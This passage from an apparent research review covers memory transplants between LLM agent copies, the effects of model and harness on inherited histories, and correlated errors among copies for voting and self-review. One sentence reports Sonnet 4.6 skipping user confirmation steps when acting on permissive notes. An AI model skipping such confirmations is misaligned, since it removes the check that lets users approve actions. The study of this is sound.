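Alisch and colleagues describe this as adopting Leonard's outreach, but Jacquelynn's account seems to have gone well beyond Leonard's. It is the only account whose message counts could have produced the transfer index of 4.7 for message rate. That index implies that Leonard's account sent only about 290 messages in its control run, so Jacquelynn's sent about four times as many. More than half of the messages from Jacquelynn's account went to agents other than Lakesha and Leonard's regular partners. Leonard's memories evidently made the account more outgoing, but they did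 not reproduce Leonard's pattern of contacts.

After receiving Jacquelynn's memories, Leonard's account sent 272 messages, all to Mary and none to Lakesha, Jacquelynn's regular partner. This seems to be because the account still followed Mary on the public feed, so the agent kept seeing Mary's posts and answering them. The transplant did not change the list of accounts the agent followed, which belongs to the platform. But the agent now answered Mary in direct messages, as Jacquelynn did, whereas Leonard had replied in public posts.

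Mary's behaviour changed too, although nobody had edited Mary's memory. In the control run, Mary addressed 574 messages to Leonard's account. After the swap, Mary sent none to that account and 30 to Jacquelynn's, which now had Leonard's memories. Alisch and colleagues conclude that Mary's side of the relationship moved with the memories within a day.

Most of the old exchange did not move to the new account, since 30 messages are only about a twentieth of 574. It is also unclear why Mary ignored 272 direct messages from Leonard's account. Perhaps Mary mainly answered public posts, and Jacquelynn's account was now the one posting in public. If so, Mary was responding to public posts rather than to anything it remembered about Leonard. Showing Mary the same messages under a different sender's name would help test this.

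Regular partners also lose touch without any transplant. In the ten ordinary worlds, a regular pair had an average chance of 0.81 of staying in contact from one hour to the next. Leonard and Mary stayed in touch in the single control run, but one run is not enough to estimate how likely they were to lose touch on their own.

### Which behaviours moved

For comparison, Alisch and colleagues exchanged Leonard's and Jacquelynn's persona prompts in another continuation, leaving their memories and histories unchanged. Of the six edited accounts, four received another agent's memory and history, and two received another agent's persona prompt. The table gives each account's average transfer index over the first 20 hours, where 0 is the account's own control run and 1 is the donor's.

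| Behaviour | Memory and history moved | Persona prompt moved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medium (direct messages or public posts) | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of narration | 0.59 | -0.9 |
| Traits expressed in text | 0.53 | -0.05 |
| Actions per hour | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reads per hour | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The medium went almost entirely with the memories and history, and the persona prompt had little influence on it. Activity level moved about equally under either transplant.

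Accounts differed widely within some of the averages. For the wording of narration, three of the four accounts with new memories had indices between 0.84 and 1.4. The average was 0.59, so the fourth must have been near -1, which means it moved away from its donor. This was probably Leonard's account, which Alisch and colleagues say stayed like itself under either transplant because it mainly answered one partner's posts.

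The researchers measured the traits and emotions that agents expressed by running the agents' text through two other language models and applying probes. Each probe is a direction in a model's activations that tracks, for example, how angry or extroverted a text sounds. The index for these scores measures only movement toward or away from the donor, unlike the distance measure in the checkpoint tests.

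The emotional profile moved 0.86 of the way with the memories and history, but the trait profile moved only 0.53. The persona prompt might explain the difference. In the ordinary worlds, agents' initial scores on the personality battery predicted their average expression on 199 of 241 trait scales but on only 2 of 11 emotion scales. But if the persona prompt fixed an agent's traits, exchanging the prompts should have moved the trait profile, and it barely moved (index -0.05). The persona test included only two accounts, so it is hard to say which result is misleading.

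The partner circle had the lowest index that Alisch and colleagues report for the memory transplants, at 0.32. They took the share of an account's messages that went to the donor's regular partners and subtracted the share that went to its own. The counts from the Leonard and Jacquelynn swap show how the average could have come about. Jacquelynn's account moved from -100 points in its control run to 37 - 10 = 27 points. If Leonard's control run wrote only to Leonard's own regular partners, the donor's value was 100, and the index is

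$$\frac{27 - (-100)}{100 - (-100)} \approx 0.64$$

Leonard's account kept writing only to Mary, so its index was 0, and the average of the two accounts is 0.32. This reconstruction suggests that the reported figure averages one account that moved most of the way with one that did not move at all. Even the 0.64 may overstate how far Leonard's relationships moved. Alisch and colleagues warn that the most active agent's regular partners were also the busiest public posters, so a recipient could have reached them just by joining the busiest conversations.

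All six accounts belong to two pairs of agents in a late phase of one world, when contact had become less frequent, and each condition ran once. Several indices are undefined for the pair with the silent agent, so some averages include fewer than four accounts. The direction of the larger effects is fairly believable, especially for narration and medium, but the exact values could easily change with another pair.

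### Changing the records about other agents

Chu and colleagues edited the other side of a relationship, the records that determine whom an agent consults. For each question, their six agents, two of which had passages with evidence, went through this procedure:

1. Every agent answers from its own passage.
2. For each agent, the harness selects whose answer it will read. It adds the predicted usefulness of each candidate to a bonus for candidates about which it is still uncertain, and takes the highest total.
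3. The agent reads the selected answer and revises its own.
4. The harness scores the revision against the correct answer and updates its record for that pair of agents.

Steps 2 to 4 happen three times per question. With $s_t$ for the score of an agent's answer after round $t$, the reward that enters the record is

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_t - s_{t-1}) + s_t\right]$$

A consultation therefore gets credit if it improves the answer or if the answer stays good, as measured by how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

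The same two agents received the evidence throughout. The harness built its records over 40 questions, and the agents then answered 40 new ones with empty, saved or shuffled records. Chu and colleagues repeated the procedure twelve times with each of two models. The table shows the effect of saved records compared with empty ones, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---:|---:|
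| Choices that consulted another agent with evidence | +4.9 points (0.8 to 9.0) | +4.1 points (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Final answer score, out of 100 | -1.3 (-3.2 to 0.6) | +0.2 (-0.6 to 1.0) |

The extra consultations were a small share of all choices and did not detectably improve the answers. With saved records, Qwen agents found a better answer than their own in 20.9% of consultations, up from 18.7%. When an agent and its peer disagreed, the agent adopted the peer's answer only about a quarter of the time. Agents could read a peer's final answer but not the passage or reasoning behind it, so they had little way to tell whether it was better than their own.

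Shuffling the records tests whether it matters which peer each one describes. Chu and colleagues measured how far each chosen peer fell short of the one that had proved most useful on average. On Qwen, this shortfall was 7.4% lower with saved records than with empty ones, while shuffled records gave almost the same result as empty ones. On Gemma, the difference between saved and shuffled records was not statistically clear. The shuffle was incomplete, because about a third of the records about agents with evidence still pointed to an agent with evidence.

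In another study, on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers moved the evidence to two different agents after the learning phase. When the roles stayed the same, saved records had made agents 3.4 points more likely to consult a peer with evidence. When the evidence moved, the estimated effect was -1.8 points, with an interval from -6.0 to 2.4. But agents with outdated records did not choose the old evidence holders detectably more often over the 40 questions, perhaps because the harness kept updating the records and may have corrected them fairly quickly. These agents chose to reread their own previous answer 5 points more often. It remained uncertain whether moving the evidence changed the effect of saved records on accuracy.

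In this experiment, whether other agents consult an agent depends on whether it receives the useful passages and on the harness's records about it. A consulted agent does not find out that another agent has read its answer. Erasing its memory would therefore leave its role intact, but changing the records about it could lead the other agents to consult a different agent.

### What stayed with the position

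In the live transplants, an agent's way of acting mostly moved with its memories and history, including its choice of medium, its emotional tone and, in three of four accounts, its narration. Its choice of partner depended much more on the account. Leonard's account kept writing to Mary because Mary's posts still reached it, while Jacquelynn's account wrote to some of Leonard's partners but also to many other agents.

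Mary's behaviour changed within a day, even though the other agents kept their own notes. An agent's reputation in others' records may hold it in its old role only until they notice the difference. That could take much longer in a workplace where colleagues contact the billing agent once a month than in a simulated society where agents talk often.

An agent's permissions may not move with its memories either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a design in which only an authorised successor may continue as a given agent, even if another copy has identical memories. Under such a rule, an agent that received a treasurer's notes might know how to approve a payment but would not be allowed to.

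An experimenter could measure how much each of these contributes by moving them one at a time. Swapping Leonard's and Jacquelynn's lists of followed accounts along with their memories would show whether Leonard's account still wrote to Mary. Swapping the two names in everyone else's notes would show how much each role depends on those notes. But if the experimenter moved everything attached to the accounts, including the persona prompts, the two agents would only have traded names, and the world should continue as it would have without the swap, apart from chance.

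## Keeping the text and changing what reads it

The transplants between copies changed the text, but every recipient read its new memory with the same weights as the donor, so they cannot show how much effect the text has by itself. To measure that, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change the harness that retrieves it, the model that reads it, or the model's activations as it reads.

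### Another memory system

An agent that improves after receiving another agent's memory may benefit from the records or from a better way of storing and finding them. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two with a 2 by 2 design, in which an agent receives the stored content, the storage and retrieval method, both or neither. The content came from programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and the agents were tested on mathematics problems (MATH). The researchers used seven transplant conditions based on this design and tested five memory systems, from simple retrieval to storage in several tiers. The agents could only retrieve old records in a static version, but also kept learning in a dynamic one.

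In the static version, the programming records helped little more than having no memory. Moving the method raised or lowered performance depending on the memory system. Of the two models tested, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the weaker gained up to 15 percentage points and the stronger up to 7. These are the largest gains, and a weaker model has more room to improve. Programming records are also an unfavourable test of content, because few of them are relevant to a mathematics problem.

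*Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* also found that memory's role depends on the harness. The researchers added a memory of past debugging to two kinds of agent, one that refines its work step by step and one that explores many versions in parallel. The step-by-step agent benefited greatly because it stopped repeating old mistakes.

A new retrieval method changes the context but not the memory store, because it fetches different records. Two copies with identical stores could therefore behave differently if their harnesses searched those stores differently.

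### Another model

A new model can read exactly the same text as the old one. In *New Model, Old Habits*, one model begins a series of linked tasks and another finishes it, with the first model's full history in context, including its written reasoning. In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six compatible products on a shared budget, one per session. Other tasks involve travel plans and web searches. The switch between models comes after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions.

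The researchers measured habits with the same formula as the transfer index, using runs in which each model worked from its own history as the controls. Fixed rules counted each habit in the agents' text. For two models of different sizes, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, the published indices imply roughly these values in the shopping tasks:

| Model that reads | Model that wrote the history | Words per search query | Sessions without a purchase |
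|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4B | 4B | 3.8 | 17% |
| 4B | 27B | 7.9 | 15% |
| 27B | 4B | 4.5 | 14% |
| 27B | 27B | 8.2 | 1% |

Query length depended almost entirely on the history. When the two readers were given the same model's history, their query lengths differed by less than one word, which might suggest that this habit is only in the text.

Completing a purchase, by contrast, depended on both the model and the history it read. Only the larger model working from its own history nearly always bought something. That history hardly helped the smaller model, which still ended 15% of its sessions without a purchase, and the larger model did almost as badly with the smaller one's history.

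Reasoning habits also moved with the history. The smaller model stated a plan in 90% of its calls and the larger one in 46%, and each roughly adopted the other's rate when given the other's history (indices of 1.06 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger). For verification, the indices were 0.68 and 0.99. But verification was measured by counting words such as "confirm" and "make sure", so a model may have picked up the phrases without checking anything more carefully.

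Some habits moved away from those of the model whose history was supplied. In the travel tasks, Gemma-4-31B's longest reasoning step in a session was much shorter than Qwen3.5-27B's, but Qwen's longest steps became even longer when it was given Gemma's history, for an index of -1.79. The researchers ran each condition once and chose mostly habits on which the two Qwen models clearly differed, so the results are not a random sample of behaviour.

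### Inheriting good habits or good results

A better model also leaves behind better results. In the shopping tasks, the larger Qwen model scored nearly 50 percentage points higher than the smaller one. The smaller model gained about 35 points when it inherited the larger one's history, but some of that gain could have come from the right products already being in the basket, without any change in its habits.

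The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures in every session before the change. The effects were smaller but followed the same general pattern. Across models and tasks, the correlation between the recipient's gain or loss and the gap between the two models was 0.91, compared with 0.93 without this restriction. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities subtract the recipient's score, so an unluckily low score would raise both. This is probably a minor problem when the gaps are as large as 50 points.

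The control is also incomplete, because two runs can fail in different ways. One agent might buy the wrong lamp cheaply while another spends most of the budget on it, which would make the next session harder for the second agent. So the record of successes does not fully explain the effect, but the researchers have not shown that copied habits caused the rest.

One result from a set of physics problems went against the usual direction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 44.9% of the later problems with its own history and 52.7% with the history of the weaker Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek's answers were cut off at the output limit in 15.2% of sessions with its own history and 6.3% with Qwen's. Switching to Qwen's history raised DeepSeek's score by 19.1 points when its own history contained a cut-off session, but by only 1.7 points otherwise. DeepSeek may have been imitating its own overlong answers, an effect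 called conversational inertia. The result is only suggestive because there were just 20 physics sequences.

### Which part of the history the new model copies

The selected habits shifted less in web search. Retrieved documents filled the context, and the harness replaced older material with a summary once the input passed 128,000 tokens. Before the first summary, several habits shifted strongly. For example, the larger Qwen model's use of quotation marks in queries moved 0.82 of the way to the smaller model's. After the summary, most habits moved back toward the recipient's usual behaviour.

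The researchers also edited the histories when they changed the model. In one version, they pruned the written reasoning but kept the actions, results and answers. In another, they replaced each session with a summary by Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the transfer index for three habits in the shopping tasks.

| Habit | Recipient | Full history | Reasoning pruned | Summaries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
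| Stating a plan | 4B | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Stating a plan | 27B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Mentioning the budget | 4B | 0.70 | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| Mentioning the budget | 27B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Words per query | 4B | 0.94 | 0.44 | -0.17 |
| Words per query | 27B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Pruning removed most of the shift in the two reasoning habits. It removed less of the shift in query length, presumably because the models could still imitate the old queries. Without the reasoning, the larger model still moved most of the way to short queries, while the smaller one moved less than halfway to long ones.

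A summary can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to its source. In web search, both Qwen models ran many more searches when working from summaries. The smaller model normally searches less than the larger one, so its increase took it past the larger model's rate and gave an index of 4.04. The larger model's increase took it further from the smaller model's rate, giving an index of -3.93. An experimenter who tested only the smaller model could have mistaken the effect of summarising for a very strong transfer of habit.

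Whether less copying helped depended on which model had written the history. Averaged over shopping, travel and web search, the smaller Qwen model completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the larger one's full history, 12.5% after pruning and 14.7% with summaries. The larger model completed 23.7% with the smaller one's full history, 25.3% after pruning and 29.9% with summaries. The larger model probably did better because it had fewer bad examples to follow. The smaller model lost good examples, but it also lost interim results and checks of the task's constraints that were in the reasoning, and it may have missed this information more.

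### The same note with a different reader

Several models pick up much the same habits from a long history, so imitation can make it seem unimportant which model reads the text. A short instruction leaves more to the model. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) studies agents that inherit records and have a limited budget for verifying them. A directive points to one record, either by its bare identifier or by a criterion the record meets.

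The GPT-5.6 models followed the directive whether it gave the criterion or the identifier. Opus 5 named the intended record in 40 of 40 episodes with the criterion and in none of 40 with the identifier. In a separate group of nine models, the criterion worked better by an average of 7.2 percentage points, with an interval that reached down to zero. Two copies whose notes differed only in this wording would therefore behave alike on GPT-5.6 and very differently on Opus 5.

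*MemoryForge* invents a lifetime of memories for a persona, which a model then reads to play that persona. Its researchers tested every pairing of GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as writer and reader of the memories, using 50 personas and 2,500 questions. Judge models scored how well the answers fitted the persona. The score depended mainly on which model played the persona, and changing the model that wrote the memories made little difference.

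The memories still raised both models' scores. On the full set of 200 personas, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4.14 out of 5 with only a brief description and 4.61 with the invented memories. Gemini's score rose from 4.54 to 4.71. The gain was larger for the model that had done worse without the memories, as in the transplants from programming to mathematics.

Both writers also started from the same description of each persona, so the comparison shows that two invented biographies of one person work about equally well. It gives little evidence about what would happen with a different person's biography. This may be why the writer mattered so little here and so much in the shopping tasks. The shopping histories contained the first model's own queries and reasoning, which the second could copy, whereas the invented memories described someone else's life.

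### The same text with an altered internal state

Researchers can also keep both the text and the weights and change the model's internal activations while it reads. Dai and Fan (2026) did this in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, using stories in which named objects start in named places and then swap places repeatedly. The model's task is to identify where an object ends up.

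The procedure, applied to the open model Gemma 4 26B, was roughly this:

1. The model reads two histories that differ in one swap, so that some objects end up in different places.
2. The researchers take the activations for the last operation in one history, the donor, from layer 8 of the model's 30 layers upward.
3. They write these values into the matching positions while the model processes the other history, whose text stays the same.
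4. They ask where the objects are, first with an immediate answer and then after the model has reasoned in writing.

When the model answered immediately, it gave the location from the donor's history in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the version of the task. Some of these answers were ordinary mistakes, since the range was still 13% to 39% in a sham edit that wrote the model's own activations back. The model could still read its own text correctly. In every version, it correctly reported the swap that differed from the donor's history in all 48 histories, even while the edit shifted its answers toward the donor's outcome.

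With reasoning switched on, the model reread the written history and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases. The text contained enough information for it to work out the locations again.

A related test shows when such a record may not be enough. Dai and Fan gave models long rows of identical items to count and replaced the activations for the last few items with those from a row of another length. Suppose the text had 20 items, the donor row had 30, and the researchers then added 5 more. A model that followed the edit would answer 35 instead of 25. gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the answer expected from the edit in 10 of 13 cases. The researchers argue that written reasoning helps less here because the items are all alike, so a running total cannot be tied to a particular place in the row.

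The object test covers one model and short histories, but it fits the earlier argument that a copy keeps no lasting private state in its activations. An experimenter can force the activations to disagree with the text, but the disagreement need not last if the text contains what the model needs and the model rereads it. Recovery also depends on the weights, because a model that could not follow the swaps would give the wrong location even with the same complete record.

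### A difference is not a behaviour

Two plants grown from different seeds in identical soil may reach different heights. The difference comes from the seeds, but neither plant could have grown without the soil. The same distinction applies to copies of a model. With $\theta$ for their shared weights and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for their contexts, an experimenter who compares them compares

$$p(y \mid \theta, c_1) \quad\text{with}\quad p(y \mid \theta, c_2)$$

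Only the context changes between the two expressions, so it accounts for the difference. But each copy's behaviour also depends on the weights $\theta$, which are the same in both. With other weights $\theta'$, the same two contexts might produce a larger difference, a smaller one or none. For example, the effect of changing the directive's wording differed between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

A note that reads "greet Maria every morning" contains very little of the resulting behaviour. The agent still has to recognise that it is morning, find Maria's address and write something suitable. The ability to do this comes from the weights, which every copy shares. On the simulated island, for example, one agent found the rock trick without any notes.

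A successful memory transplant between copies therefore shows only that the text is enough to reproduce the habits in a model with those weights. If a provider moved all the copies to a newer model and left their files alone, their habits and the differences between them might change. Habits with many worked examples in the history would probably persist for a while, since a new model tends to imitate the examples. A habit that rests on one brief instruction could disappear at once, or appear for the first time if the old model had not been following it.

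In Liang and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 skipped confirmation far more often than Fable 5 when both had notes in context. But each model had written its own notes, so Fable 5 may have written safer notes or been less willing to act on permissive ones. Giving Fable 5 the notes that Sonnet 4.6 wrote would help to distinguish these explanations.

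## Whether separate memories make errors independent

If copies get their abilities from the same weights, they may get their mistakes from them too. This matters to anyone who asks ten copies the same question and trusts the most common answer, because asking more copies helps only to the extent that they make mistakes on different questions.

### Different behaviour, same mistakes

Two copies make independent errors if one copy is equally likely to get a question wrong whether or not the other does. Suppose each copy gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four questions. If they fail on the same 20, asking the second copy never reveals a mistake by the first.

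You can't tell which of these is true from how differently the copies behave. One may write long, cautious answers and the other a single line because their notes record different users' preferences, yet both may repeat the same popular misconception. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern in teams of copies that estimated quantities. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers more than four times as spread out, but they still centered on nearly the same wrong value, so the error of a team's combined estimate changed by only about 1% at most.

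### The part that separate memories leave

Let $e(q,c)$ be the probability that the model gets question $q$ wrong with context $c$. Averaging over all the contexts a copy might have gives the question's average error rate:

$$p(q) = \mathbb{E}_c[e(q,c)]$$

Now suppose that two copies draw their contexts independently for each question. Let $X_A$ be 1 if copy A is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define $X_B$ in the same way. On any given question, nothing connects the two copies' contexts or their random draws, so both are wrong with probability $p(q)^2$. Over all questions, the covariance of their errors is

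$$\text{Cov}(X_A, X_B) = \mathbb{E}_q[p(q)^2] - \left(\mathbb{E}_q[p(q)]\right)^2 = \text{Var}_q(p(q))$$

This covariance is zero only if the average error rate is the same for every question. Otherwise it is positive, so separate memories are not enough to make errors independent. The correlation $r$ is the covariance divided by the variance of a single copy's errors, $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the overall error rate.

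For example, suppose copies are wrong 5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 80% of the time on the rest. Each copy is then wrong on 20% of all questions. Two copies are both wrong on 13% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.09 / 0.16, or about 0.56.

If both copies always had the same context, the covariance would be larger:

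$$\text{Var}_q(p(q)) + \mathbb{E}_q[\text{Var}_c(e(q,c))]$$

The second term is the effect of particular memories on particular questions, and separate memories remove it. In an extreme case, false notes cause every mistake, and each set of notes causes mistakes on a random fifth of the questions. Then $p(q)$ is 0.2 for every question, and two copies make independent errors if their notes are separate but identical errors if they share the same notes.

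Real agents keep one memory for many questions, so the covariance for a particular pair can be higher or lower than the formula gives. It can even be negative if each copy's notes cover what the other's lack. The average over many pairs with independently acquired memories still matches the formula. But copies that talk to each other or read the same misleading web page do not have independent contexts, which usually increases the covariance.

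### Hard questions and shared weights

Some of this covariance comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from the model, just as two strangers who take the same exam tend to miss the same hard questions. Measuring how much the shared weights contribute requires comparing copies of one model with agents that run on different models.

Fortuna and Bertalanič made this comparison with 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion weights. They collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 estimation questions and measured each error in powers of ten. The copies had identical prompts and no memories, so their answers differed only by chance. On any one question, the copies' deviations from the model's average answer were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, the errors of two copies of one model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models.

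About two thirds of the correlation between copies therefore also appears between different models. Ordinary difficulty explains only part of this, because different models learn from similar text and can pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Comparing copies with different models isolates the effect of one particular set of weights, but it probably understates how much copies share through training.

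Different models' errors are also highly correlated on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69. Models typically failed together when the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous or misleading, so having separate weights does little to make errors independent if every model reads the same bad source.

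### How many opinions ten copies are worth

The design effect, which corrects for correlated agents in an experiment, also gives the effective number of opinions among $n$ copies. If their errors all have the same variance and every pair has correlation $r$, the average of the $n$ errors varies as much as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Ten copies at $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent opinions. At $r = 0.1$ they are equivalent to 10 / 1.9, or about 5.3. Adding more copies cannot raise this number above $1/r$, which is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. With the correlations that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured, thirty copies of one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent opinions, and thirty answers from different models to about 1.65. The measured median error of a team of thirty copies was only 1.7%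 lower than a single copy's.

The formula describes averages and can mislead when applied to votes. In the earlier example with $r = 0.56$, a majority vote among many copies would be right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the hard ones. Its error rate would be 20%, the same as a single copy's. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a different case, where all agents copy one common vote some of the time and vote independently otherwise. If they copied the common vote 56% of the time, the correlation would again be 0.56, but a majority vote among many agents would be wrong only about 11% of the time.

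The accuracy of a vote also depends on whether copies that fail on the same question give the same wrong answer. If 80% of copies are wrong but split evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 8% of the votes and the right one wins with 20%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states more generally that, as independent samples from one model accumulate, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common one.

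### Copies with different instructions

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors correlate among copies that have built up separate memories. The closest measurements are of copies given different persona prompts or instructions.

In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had a model create teams of five medical specialists, all running on that model, to diagnose written cases. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation between agents' errors was 0.690 when they had the same persona and 0.648 when they had different ones. On a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. By the formula, five Qwen agents are worth 1.33 independent opinions with the same persona and 1.39 with different ones.

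Personas had a greater effect in some parts of *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on the same model, judged claims against evidence. The correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors was 0.98 on one dataset and 0.29 on another. A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the group is more accurate, because a skeptic that rejects well-supported claims lowers it by making mistakes that the advocate doesn't.

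Changing the form of the answer can also make errors a little more independent. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

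Giving agents different long memories might make their errors more independent than giving them different persona prompts, because a memory can contain facts and false beliefs about the questions themselves. A persona prompt mostly changes how a model approaches a question rather than what it knows.

### The island and the repeated worlds

The simulated island provides some evidence that separate memories make errors independent, because its agents recorded different false beliefs. Their discoveries were more alike, with seven of the thirteen agents recording the technique of jumping before a throw and eight reaching the top of the Spire. But correct discoveries about one island have to agree, and there are many ways to be wrong, so we can learn little about the weights from this contrast. A better test would be to ask every agent the same questions about the island's physics and correlate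 their mistakes. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, so the test could compare mistakes across models.

The repeated social worlds provide more data, though on friendships rather than errors. In each of the ten worlds that Alisch and colleagues ran, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became regular partners. Twenty-three pairs did so in four or more worlds. Some agents have more partners than others, so the researchers reshuffled the partners while keeping the number each agent had. After reshuffling, an average of 12.2 pairs recurred in four or more worlds, and only rarely did more than 18. Some pairs were evidently more likely to form, whatever happened in a particular world.

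However, the effect is small. The published counts imply that two worlds shared about 8.8 regular pairs on average, compared with about 7.6 for the reshuffled worlds and 5.3 if every pair were equally likely. The correlation between two worlds is only about 0.05, so most of the pairings depended on what happened in each world.

The persona prompts were the same in every world, so they could also have contributed to the recurring pairs. But they were not enough by themselves, because the pattern disappeared when the same personas ran on Llama 4 Scout. In ten worlds with that model, no pair formed four or more times, although 1.9 such pairs were expected. The same proportional excess as in the original worlds would have produced about 3.7. Three other sets of personas also showed no excess. Their counts were all below expectation, but each set ran in only five worlds, too few to detect an effect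 of this size reliably.

### Review in a fresh session

People often ask a model to check work that the same model produced. If the conversation that produced the work makes its mistakes harder for the model to notice, a copy without that conversation should be a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error.

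A review by the same model in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, but the difference was not significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh review. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued more strongly for fresh sessions, but the newer analysis excludes a run whose records may not have been unedited model output. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, so the two kinds of review differed in more than the conversation.

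Song also compared which errors the reviewers found. The overlap is the number of errors both found divided by the number that either found.

| Reviews compared | Average overlap |
|---|---:|
| Same model, two fresh sessions | 52.2% |
| Same model, fresh and original session | 59.9% |
| Different models, both without the original conversation | About 41% |

The second row shows more overlap than the first. It should show less if the original conversation had created particular blind spots, so there is no sign that the conversation changed which errors the model could find. Changing the model made more difference. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

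Part of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair. The two models' findings also overlapped more than they would have if the models were independent. Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, while independent reviewers would have had about 24 in common.

The planted errors are also an easier test than a model's real mistakes. According to Song's logs, Opus itself inserted them on instruction. A false belief that the model actually holds would probably affect both the author and a fresh reviewer, because a new session would not remove it.

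### Resetting and merging memories

Suppose three copies all miss the same 20 of 100 questions because of their weights, and each also misses 10 others because of its own false notes. The table shows how their errors would change, ignoring chance variation and any useful notes that a reset would delete.

| Memories | Wrong per copy | Correlation | Wrong by majority vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate | 30 | 0.52 | 20 |
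| All deleted | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Merged, false notes kept | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Merged, false notes corrected | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Merged, also fixing half the shared errors | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Resetting the copies' memories makes each copy more accurate but also makes their errors identical. The reset does not make a majority vote more accurate, because when a false note misled one copy, the other two already outvoted that copy. A reset would reduce the correlation between the copies' errors only if they had been sharing a harmful text, such as the same misleading summary.

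Merging gives every copy the same notes, so it should raise the correlation between their errors. It can still help, as in the last row, if one copy's notes contain something the others need. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them reached a success rate of 62% after 50 questions each. An agent working alone needed 500 questions to do as well. The experiment did not measure whether sharing also made the agents' errors more correlated.

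Conversation also merges the agents' contexts. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents that debated or passed answers along a chain often had more strongly correlated errors than agents working separately. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five see and revise each other's estimates, disagreement fell by 93%, but the error that all the copies shared on each question hardly changed. Agreement after such a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

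### Measuring the correlation with a swap

Swapping memories could show how much of the correlation between copies' errors comes from memory and how much from the weights. An experimenter would let several copies build up separate memories, save each copy, and ask each one the same questions several times to separate lasting errors from chance ones.

A full swap between identical copies would only exchange their results, so it is more informative to cross two memories, A and B, with two models:

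| | Memory A | Memory B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Errors of model 1 with A | Errors of model 1 with B |
| Model 2 | Errors of model 2 with A | Errors of model 2 with B |

Errors should correlate most strongly within a row if they depend mainly on the weights, and within a column if they depend mainly on memory. The diagonal pairs share neither, so they give a baseline for how much correlation comes from question difficulty. Running each model with an empty memory would show which mistakes it makes without notes.

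The experimenter should correlate errors rather than answers, because two accurate copies will agree whenever both are right. The experimenter can also take the questions that model 1 misses with memory A but not with memory B, and check whether model 2 misses them too when it reads A. The experimenter should select these questions from one set of runs and make the comparison on another, since some of the original misses will have been bad luck.

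## What it means that differences can be copied or erased

Copies that miss the same questions are not independent in the statistical sense. Another argument denies them independence even if their errors have nothing in common, because someone else can edit the text that sets them apart:

1. Copies of one model differ only through their contexts.
2. Whoever can write to a copy's context can erase the difference or give it to another copy.
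3. A difference that someone else can erase at will does not make a copy independent.
4. So copies of one model are not independent, however differently they behave.

### What an editor can reach

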